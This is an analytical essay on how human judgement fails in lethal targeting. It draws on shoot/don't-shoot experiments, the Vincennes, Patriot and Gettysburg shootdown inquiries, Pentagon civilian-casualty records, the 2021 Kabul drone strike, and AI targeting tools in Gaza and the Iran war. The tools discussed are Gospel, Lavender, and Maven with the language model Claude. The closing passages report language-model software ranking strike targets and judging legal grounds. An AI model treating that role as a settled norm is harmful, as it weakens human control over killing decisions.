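Pressure for results could lead to wrongful attacks even when commanders judge targets accurately. Suppose a commander considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the object is a launcher exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If superiors complain about every escaped launcher and the commander comes to treat a wrongful strike as only three times as bad, the required chance falls to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Even if calm, rested and accurate about the odds, the commander will now approve strikes with a 75% to 90% chance of hitting a launcher, which would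 previously have been refused.

More sleep or stress training wouldn't correct this, because the commander's judgement of the object hasn't changed. Superiors would have to change what they reward. The numbers are invented. Only an experiment with officers who have quotas, rivals or impatient superiors could show how much those pressures change real commanders' decisions to shoot.

### What training changes

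Training seems to improve speed and aim more reliably than restraint. In Horn's experiment, civilians failed to shoot armed people more often than police officers did, but both groups shot equally many people by mistake. In the Canadian study, average performance rose from 50% among officers with basic training to 74% among elite tactical officers, yet each further level of training raised the estimated odds of shooting the man with the knife by 37%. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from the same 14 errors and its margin of error nearly includes no effect.

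Biggs's force-on-force course produced the most encouraging result. Seven of the 24 men shot somebody unarmed before the course and none did afterwards, although one man missed the second test because of illness. If training had made no difference, the chance of seven men changing in one direction and none in the other would be about one in 64. But the study had no untrained comparison group, as the researchers acknowledge. The men also knew from the first test that some people in the building would be unarmed, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the test.

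Dutch special forces likewise fired fewer wrongful shots than support soldiers in the virtual rooms, averaging 0.27 against 0.88. The army had selected the special forces more strictly, and they had served longer, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from their training.

Better-controlled experiments have other limitations. Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, randomly assigned 52 police cadets to training in attention or in marksmanship. The attention group became faster, but none of the cadets shot anyone by mistake, so the experiment could not show whether the training prevents wrongful shots. *Response Inhibition and Shooting Performance Under Threat*, a student thesis, describes an earlier experiment in which short exercises in holding back a response reduced civilian casualties in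 a simulated shooting task. Participants faced no threat, however, and fear may be what makes holding back difficult.

Badly designed practice could teach people to look for the wrong thing. *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments* (2021) warns that trainees may recognise hostile practice targets by their scoring rings and bullet holes, which harmless targets lack. A targeting simulator would have a similar fault if almost every vehicle labelled as a launcher was one, because trainees could score well by trusting the label.

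### Whether distance from danger improves judgement

The cannon experiment supports the claim that people judge better when they are safe. Distance also lets them wait. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* describes an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for certainty may therefore be shot first, whereas a remote operator who waits risks only losing the target, unless it is about to fire on somebody else.

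But the same cannon experiment suggests that keeping operators safe would prevent only some wrongful shots. When the cannon was off, officers still fired two-thirds as many wrongful shots as when it was on. Zanesco's soldiers made many such errors in complete safety, and Horn's participants made more of them just because they had a complicated message to process. If an army moves its operators to a safe building and then gives each of them three times as many screens, the extra workload could cancel out the benefit of safety. None of these experiments compared people making the same decision under fire and far away, so the net effect is unknown.

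Firing a fire-and-forget weapon from farther away also leaves more time for somebody to walk into the target area after release. The missile in the attack on the farm flew eight kilometres in 32 seconds. A team two kilometres away would have been in more danger, but its missile would have hit in eight seconds. If people arrive at the earlier rate of one every twenty minutes, the chance that somebody walks into the target area during the flight is 0.7% from two kilometres and 2.6% from eight. The team eight kilometres away is safer and may judge the scene better at release, but it has to predict what will happen there over 32 seconds instead of eight.

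## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

Official investigators of mistaken shootdowns can study how trained crews acted with live missiles, which researchers can't give to participants in experiments. They can sometimes use recordings from the ship or battery to compare what the screens showed with what the crew believed. Inquiries are weaker than experiments in that they cover only failures and the armed forces that run them are often investigating themselves.

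### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, recorded the whole engagement on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses the tapes to reconstruct it almost second by second.

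Aegis picked up the airliner at 06:47 GMT, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required. At 06:50 a petty officer announced that it was probably an F-14 fighter. The captain told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off at that range because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. The airliner didn't answer repeated radio warnings. At 06:54:05 the captain turned the firing key. The first missile left 17 seconds later and hit 21 seconds after that.

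The investigators calculated that the captain had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds. The general who headed US Central Command put the time for the actual decision at under a minute. Throughout, the captain was also directing the gun battle, which he considered the more immediate danger.

| | Recorded by Aegis just before launch | Reported by the crew |
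|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | One that any aircraft can send | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Height | About 12,400 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 380 knots | 445 knots |

The mistake about the code began with the equipment. A petty officer read transponder codes on a separate display, which received them from a fixed distance from the ship, so the operator had to adjust it to follow an aircraft. The petty officer selected the airliner as it left the runway but didn't adjust the display for almost 90 seconds. The investigators concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

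The investigators found the mistake about height harder to explain. A second petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the console showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that this sailor, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment", which closely resembles confirmation bias. The investigators also raised a simpler possibility, that in the excitement somebody had confused the aircraft's range, which was falling, with its height.

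The captain's air-warfare adviser could have caught the error by glancing at the console in front of him. Instead he passed the report on, and later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. His mistake was trusting his colleagues too much, rather than trusting a machine too much. Another officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, and the engagement continued.

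The tapes also recorded some of the crew coping badly. One operator pressed the same button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it kept entering the commands in the wrong order.

### What Aegis displayed

Later accounts differ on how much Aegis got right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Washington research centre CSET, states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. The Department of Defense report supports only the claim that it was ascending. In an endorsement attached to the report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Since Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner,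 the crew missed correct readings of height and speed but did not overrule a correct identification.

Even the correct readings took effort to find, because the large screens in front of the captain could not display height and people had to look it up on a smaller console. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that confusing interfaces like these often arise because the military lets operators comment on software only at the end of development, when it is too late to change the design. That explanation also fits the transponder display. It is an alternative to the explanation from stress, though a badly designed screen probably does the most harm to someone already frightened and busy.

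Senior officers disagreed about whether the misreadings mattered. The admiral who led the investigation believed that a captain relying only on Aegis data might not have fired. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that the misreadings changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and the captain would have faced the same silent aircraft with the same few minutes to decide. On that view, the standing order to treat unknown aircraft from Iran as enemies contributed as much to the shootdown as the crew's mistakes. Central Command said it would have the order corrected.

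All three officers cleared the captain, and the chairman held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. They had an obvious interest in these conclusions. The evidence about the crew is more credible because it comes from the ship's recordings and embarrassed the Navy.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot does much the same job on land as Aegis does at sea. Its computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the jet's transponder, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal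 Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Army had programmed the computer with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. It had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of transponder query that could have identified the jet. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit.

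US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The two accounts are compatible but imply different remedies. An air force that blames the transponder will fix it, leaving crews no better trained for the next aircraft whose equipment fails.

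When most aircraft are friendly, a missing transponder reply is weak evidence of a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every enemy missile, that 1% of them have dead transponders, and that missiles never reply. The battery then meets three silent friendly aircraft for each missile. If one in ten of those aircraft also matches the computer's criteria for a missile's flight path, and every missile does, about 23% of the tracks the computer labels "missile" are friendly. If tighter criteria reduce the matches to one in a hundred, the share falls to about 3%. The British investigators wanted tighter criteria for this sort of reason, though such criteria might miss a missile on an unusual path.

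The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have prevented the shootdown even if the crew had not used the time to think, whereas most arguments for giving operators more time assume that they will.

Less is public about the second shootdown, on 2 April 2003, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary of the investigation didn't explain the misidentification or specify the violations. Writers often cite this case as an example of automation bias, but it could equally be an example of soldiers launching without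 the required approval.

The evidence about Patriot crews in general is better. In a briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills needed for situational awareness had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also criticised the military's poor systems for telling friend from foe, a weakness it called "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

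### Ukraine International Airlines 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but did not close its airspace. Later that morning, while it was still dark, a mobile air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the air-defence unit had changed position and failed to realign its equipment, so every bearing was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to consult the command centre, but the message didn't get through. He fired without permission, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. When it kept flying, he fired a second missile about half a minute after the first.

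On this account, the operator believed a false picture that his own unit had created, and he had nothing else to check it against. Only Iran holds the unit's records, and a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government complained that Iran had not produced evidence for important parts of this account. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the operator's judgement than the Vincennes case, where outsiders can compare the tapes with the testimony. The team also held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open.

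### Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking US ships for months.

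Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) sets out the timeline from the Navy's 152-page inquiry. The data link that shared aircraft positions between ships and jets was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's equipment for querying transponders was also faulty. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the two jets as "unknown". The watchstanders didn't know the identification equipment wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that no friendly aircraft was there.

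The two launches came within about a minute of each other. At about the same time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had labelled a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. By then the cruiser had a third jet in its sights, but it didn't fire. An attack can be called off only if somebody realises that it should be. In this case, the lawyer and the pilots under attack realised it first.

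The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

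The Gettysburg investigators applied a stricter standard than the Vincennes investigators had in 1988. They judged the decision to fire against all the information available to the captain and found it wrong, whereas the Vincennes investigators asked whether the captain had acted reasonably on what the crew told him. By the Gettysburg standard, the correct altitude shown on a console a few feet away would have counted against the captain of the Vincennes.

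Better technology did not prevent the mistake. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than the Vincennes and much better links to other sensors. Those links may have made matters worse on the night they failed, if the crew had come to depend on them.

A similar gap in shared information may explain why Kuwaiti F/A-18s shot down three US F-15Es in 2026. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwait's air picture not being connected to those of its allies. The group campaigns for missile defence, so its account is weaker evidence than the findings of an official inquiry would be.

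### Trusting the wrong label and missing the right reading

The Tornado and Iran Air cases seem to call for opposite remedies. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification from the computer, so more scepticism about the machine might have saved the Tornado. Closer attention to the machine might have saved the airliner, because the Vincennes crew had correct readings but did not base their decision on them.

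Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the difference to the two services' practices. Both systems can run at several levels of automation, up to firing by themselves unless a person stops them. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, though in some of the 2003 incidents the system required a person to confirm the shot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and warned them in training that transponder equipment could fail. The researchers conclude that the Army's practices favoured the system's decisions while the Navy's favoured human decisions, and that neither removed the risk.

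The comparison is useful, but it rests on very few accidents, fifteen years apart, and the two services faced different threats. A ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do. The Gettysburg shootdown, a month after the paper appeared, also complicates the comparison. A Navy crew, from the supposedly sceptical tradition, made something close to an error of omission when it assumed that its identification equipment worked and missed two friendly jets that the equipment had failed to flag.

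The more basic problem was that both crews acted on a conclusion without checking it against a separate source. The Vincennes crew could have checked a console within reach. The Patriot battery went to war without much of the equipment it would have needed for such a check, so telling its crew to be more sceptical would have achieved little.

### Whether a small human role has become normal

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the accidents are part of a longer trend. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft, including those in the Vincennes, Patriot and Tehran cases. They found that as militaries automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them, which is the role in which the out-of-the-loop problem arises.

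More broadly, Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm among states that a small human role in a decision to fire is appropriate. Diplomats at the United Nations have been discussing how much human control the law should require over autonomous weapons, and tend to treat air defence as unproblematic. If Bode and Watts are right, the diplomats may write a standard that existing practice has already made meaningless. Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output.

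The catalogue is good evidence that automation has spread, but weaker evidence of a norm, since it is hard to show that officials hold a norm they have never stated. The inquiries also provide some evidence against such a norm. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to do more, and the British investigators criticised the training that taught crews to trust the system. Bode and Watts can answer that such criticism changed only tactics, while militaries kept adding automated features.

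Defenders of these systems argue that the threats are too fast for any alternative. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs noted in the Department of Defense report that Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could reach a ship in seconds. A year before the Vincennes fired too readily, an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark never fired back. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Truman's strike group shot down two real cruise missiles and two drones around the time of the Gettysburg's mistake.

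These successes strongly support having such weapons and automating the defence against ballistic missiles, but they don't show that every engagement needs the same haste. The Tornado was not a ballistic missile, and waiting would probably have saved it. An army could let the system fire quickly at one kind of threat and require more checking for another, though a battery under attack from both would have to tell them apart.

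### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries can show how control failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails, because usually nobody writes a report when a crew doubts a false label and holds fire. A press account of the 2003 war, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes one near miss. A journalist in a Patriot command post watched the operators staring at their screens until a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting, "Don't shoot!" The system had been displaying missiles that didn't exist and labelling some friendly aircraft as missiles.

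The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives a rare overall figure of 18% for the share of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 war that were against friendly aircraft. This is consistent with two aircraft and nine ballistic missiles (2/11). The figure measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, not the risk to a passing aircraft. If 10,000 friendly flights had come within range, the same two losses would make that risk one in 5,000. To judge the crews, we would also need to know how many false labels they rejected, which neither number shows.

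Investigators also know the outcome. The Vincennes report lists sixteen reasons the captain gave for believing the aircraft was hostile, and several were true: it was flying towards the ship, it didn't answer, and it came from an airfield that fighters used. The false reports about its code and height stand out in hindsight, but at the time they were two items among many and agreed with the rest.

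### From aircraft to targets on the ground

Much of this would apply to a team firing at a lorry. The error on the Vincennes passed from a petty officer to an adviser and then to the captain, and people gave it more weight as it was passed on. The same happened with the word "launcher" in the attack on the farm. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the lack of output from a broken system for information. An operator could make the same mistake if the software draws no warning box around an ambulance.

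Air-defence crews, however, had more reason to hurry, because they believed that a missile or fighter was about to kill them. A distant operator usually risks only losing the target, and so is probably under less pressure than these crews were.

Civilians on the ground, such as farmers, are harder to identify than airliners because they have no transponders, published routes or radios on which to hear a warning. But a drone's camera can show a farmer to its operator, whereas the captain of the Vincennes saw the airliner only as a symbol on a display.

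The shootdowns also provide no evidence about people who arrive after launch, because nobody can board an airliner in flight. These crews made their mistakes before they fired, so the cases bear on the judgement at release, not on how well an operator predicts the scene at impact. They also provide evidence about abort windows, the time in which a crew can still stop an attack. The missiles that the two cruisers fired need the ship's radar to illuminate the target in the last seconds, which in principle gives a crew more control after launch than the operator of a fire-and-forget weapon has. On the Vincennes, 38 seconds passed between the turn of the key and the impact, 21 of them after launch, and nobody tried to stop the attack because the crew still believed that the target was an F-14.

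Without its tapes, the Navy would have had only the crew's testimony about Iran Air 655. Several sailors remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, a height it passed through as it fell towards the sea, about half a minute after the missiles hit it. Such records are scarce for loitering munitions, to which Bode and Watts later extended their work.

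## Civilian deaths in strikes on fleeting targets

The US military writes an assessment whenever it learns that an air strike may have killed civilians. These assessments cover hundreds of strikes on ground targets, most of which were dynamic strikes, whereas the shootdown inquiries cover a handful of cases. But the assessments include only strikes after which somebody reported harm, and the officers who write them almost never visit the site.

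### How the military counts civilian deaths

Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed 1,311 of these assessments for The New York Times, which had sued to get them. The assessments cover strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and the military holds at least 1,555 more. Officers found the allegation "credible" in 216 of the 1,311, meaning they judged that the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. The US Department of War (2026) still uses this standard.

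A rejected allegation may still be true. Officers made more than half of the rejections because they found either no matching strike or too many possible matches in their logs, which had gaps. In the whole collection, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mainly on video, which can show people in a street but not under a roof.

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study the Pentagon commissioned from the research institute RAND, similarly found that the military in practice demanded more proof than its own standard requires. Official and outside counts can differ widely. For the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, the Pentagon acknowledged 178 civilian deaths, while outside organisations identified 744 people whose deaths they attributed to US strikes,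 according to *Civilian Casualties*, a RAND article reposted by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently.

The Times therefore sent reporters to the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the accepted cases, they found both the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike.

### Mistaken identity, unseen families and late arrivals

The table compares the causes of harm in the Pentagon's accepted cases with those at the sites the reporters visited. A dash means Khan gives no figure. The harm from one strike can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

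| Cause | Pentagon cases | Pentagon casualties | Incidents at visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Civilians present but undetected | A fifth | Slightly less | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Somebody entered the area after release | Over half | 10% | – | – |
| Secondary explosion | – | Nearly a third | – | Half |

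The third row is the best field evidence on people who arrive after the operator's last look. It probably overstates the share of harmful strikes that involve such arrivals, because reviewers can easily confirm on video that a pedestrian walked into view, but not that a family was asleep indoors. These cases also tend to involve only one or two victims each.

Even careful operators can kill civilians who enter the target area late. In March 2017, a team attacking near a mortar in Mosul twice called off the release because civilians had come into view, then fired and killed a man pushing a cart. In another Mosul strike, on an important target at a funeral, the team had two aircraft zoomed in on the target and none watching the wider scene. The military's review suggested adding another aircraft. An extra aircraft might have shown people approaching before release, but seeing them after release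 helps only if the weapon has an abort window.

The two figures for mistaken identity differ partly because the military often can't detect this error. If a crew mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it will record a dead fighter, and video of the wreckage won't reveal the mistake. A 2018 Joint Staff review nevertheless concluded that the process for identifying targets "has sufficient guidance and structure", as quoted by the Nuhanovic Foundation. Two members of the study group dissented in a footnote, naming misidentification as a main cause of civilian casualties.

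One dissenter was Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, the research organisation that worked with RAND on the Pentagon study. Lewis co-wrote that study and gave Khan an interview, so these criticisms are less independent than they look. But CNA's own work draws on a much larger set of cases. Its *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) sorts several thousand incidents into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification. Its *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies twelve pathways to harm and finds at least one in every incident it examined.

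### Whether dynamic strikes harm more civilians

No public count seems to show how many civilians are harmed per dynamic strike and per deliberate strike. Khan reports that dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), and RAND found the same in Raqqa. Dynamic strikes would therefore account for most civilian deaths even if each were as safe as a deliberate strike.

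Some evidence suggests that strikes on fleeting targets are more dangerous to civilians than planned strikes. In *Troops in Contact* (2008), Human Rights Watch found that planned air strikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians. Most of the heavy civilian losses came from strikes carried out at short notice, often to help soldiers under fire. In Raqqa, when snipers pinned down allied fighters, US crews often had only minutes to assess a target and look for civilians. Khan found that analysts sometimes decided an area was clear of civilians after as little as eleven seconds of video.

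At the sites the Times visited, however, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. That comparison rests on very few strikes, since 17% of 35 sites would be about six. One preplanned attack in January 2017, on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters, killed 16 people in three civilian homes and left three ISIS buildings down the street untouched.

Even a strike planned months ahead may also follow only brief surveillance of the target. Before the strikes in Tabqa, Syria, the military had known of two suspected headquarters for months, but only from a single report on each. It had one minute of video of the first and less than two minutes of the second. The strikes on these and two other targets killed at least ten civilians.

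Even a complete count could mislead if dynamic strikes took place in cities more often than deliberate ones. In an invented example, a strike harms civilians 10% of the time in a city and 1% of the time in open country, however long anyone spends on it. If 80% of dynamic strikes but only 20% of deliberate ones take place in cities, 8.2% of dynamic strikes will harm civilians, compared with 2.8% of deliberate ones. Dynamic strikes would harm civilians about three times as often, even though hurry had no effect.

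The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Military Times (2016) gives a bank in Mosul as an example of a deliberate target, and commanders may plan such strikes carefully because many people live nearby. In 2015 planners spent a long time choosing munitions to strike a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and their model predicted no civilian deaths. The explosives inside the factory blew up and killed as many as 70 people.

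### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The best-known mistaken strike of recent years came after hours of surveillance. On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, drone crews began following a white Corolla.

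The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. Over about eight hours, the crews and analysts watched him drive around the city, stop at several places and pick up a laptop bag. Analysts concluded that a package contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size", according to parts of a military investigation obtained by the Times and quoted by Truthout. The analysts took his "erratic route" as a sign that he was trying to avoid surveillance. Reporters later established that he had been giving colleagues lifts and collecting water.

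Shortly before five in the afternoon, Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home and a drone fired a Hellfire missile at his car. It killed him and nine members of his family. CIVIC, which campaigns for the protection of civilians, lists seven of the ten as 16 or under and the youngest as two years old.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He attributed it to "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", The Intercept (2021) reports, and found no violation of the laws of war. He told reporters that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, but that the child was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for one.

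The CIA also had a drone over the car, and CNN reported that the agency warned of children only seconds before impact, when the missile was already in the air. A Hellfire fired from a drone usually follows a laser spot, so a crew can sometimes steer it away from people, but only if someone acts on a warning in time, and the CIA's warning came too late for that.

Analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. The military continued to defend the strike in public, then admitted the mistake on 17 September. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages from an unfinished inquiry into the strike.

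### Why eight hours of watching did not help

The Kabul strike is strong evidence that more time is not enough to prevent misidentification. Longer surveillance can even make a mistaken observer more certain. As a hypothetical example, suppose the odds that a particular Corolla belongs to a bomber start at 1 to 100. Analysts watch the driver do ten ordinary things, such as carrying a bag or stopping at a house, and assume that a bomber is twice as likely as another driver to do each one. After five observations, they would put the chance of a bomber at 24% and might hold fire. After ten, the odds would be 1,024 to 100, or a 91% chance. If bombers and other drivers are in fact equally likely to do these things, the chance should have stayed at about 1%.

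Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, describes a coalition strike in Raqqa in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians after six hours of observation. The coalition had wrongly judged that they were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests.

Time helps if somebody uses it to get a different kind of evidence. In November 2016 US forces bombed a compound north of Raqqa that they took for an explosives factory, because they had seen white bags that they thought held ammonium nitrate. Reviewers later examined six months of images of the compound and concluded that it was more likely a cotton gin. In another case, analysts in Qatar rewatched 17 minutes of grainy video on a 62-inch screen and realised that an "unknown heavy object" dragged by a man was probably a child. Fresh viewers corrected both errors, but only after people had died. Unlike the original teams, the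 reviewers also had the advantage of knowing that something might have gone wrong.

The crews in Kabul had all day to work out who Ahmadi was, but they thought an attack was imminent and had to decide quickly once the car stopped. With two more minutes and someone assigned to look for children, they might have noticed the child on the video, even if they all still believed the driver was a bomber.

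Lewis considers the strike typical, and told PBS that the same patterns had appeared repeatedly in thousands of strikes. Commanders have denied any systemic problem.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Most of the strikes described so far began with people studying video. Israel and the United States now also use software that suggests targets much faster than analysts could find them.

In a November 2023 statement on its website, the Israeli military described one of its systems, Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly by giving recommendations to a human analyst. Gospel mainly suggests buildings and other sites as targets. In an interview that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that a machine had generated a hundred targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where analysts had previously produced about fifty a year.

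Much less is on the record about Lavender, which reportedly marks individual people. The main source is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army relied on the system in this way knowing that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

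The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts only partly conflict. The rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on each one, and six officers are too few to establish what the whole army did. Timed review logs would settle the question, but the military hasn't published any. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above to "bring us more targets". That pressure could outweigh the distrust of software that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment with a replica system.

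If the 20-second figure is right, a shortage of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. Checking 37,000 names at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Fifty analysts spending 20 minutes on each name could have finished in about a month. An army at war might find that too slow, but that would be a choice about staff and priorities. More time also wouldn't have helped much if the reviewer's only task was to confirm that the target was male, because a man whom the software had confused with a militant would pass that check however long it took.

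The officers also described two problems that better identity checks wouldn't fix. They said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and that it sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again before the attack.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States has been more open about its use of AI against Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

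RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI could reduce tasks from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the Maven software, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them. The Guardian reported that Maven also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

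A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but the interval between strikes isn't the time spent deciding on each one. Planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and many people can review targets at once. A hundred officers working eight hours each could spend 48 minutes on each target, while ten could spend less than five. Judging how carefully anyone checked the targets therefore requires knowing the number of reviewers as well as the pace of the strikes.

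One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump at first suggested that Iran could be to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible and that planners may have used outdated targeting data. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

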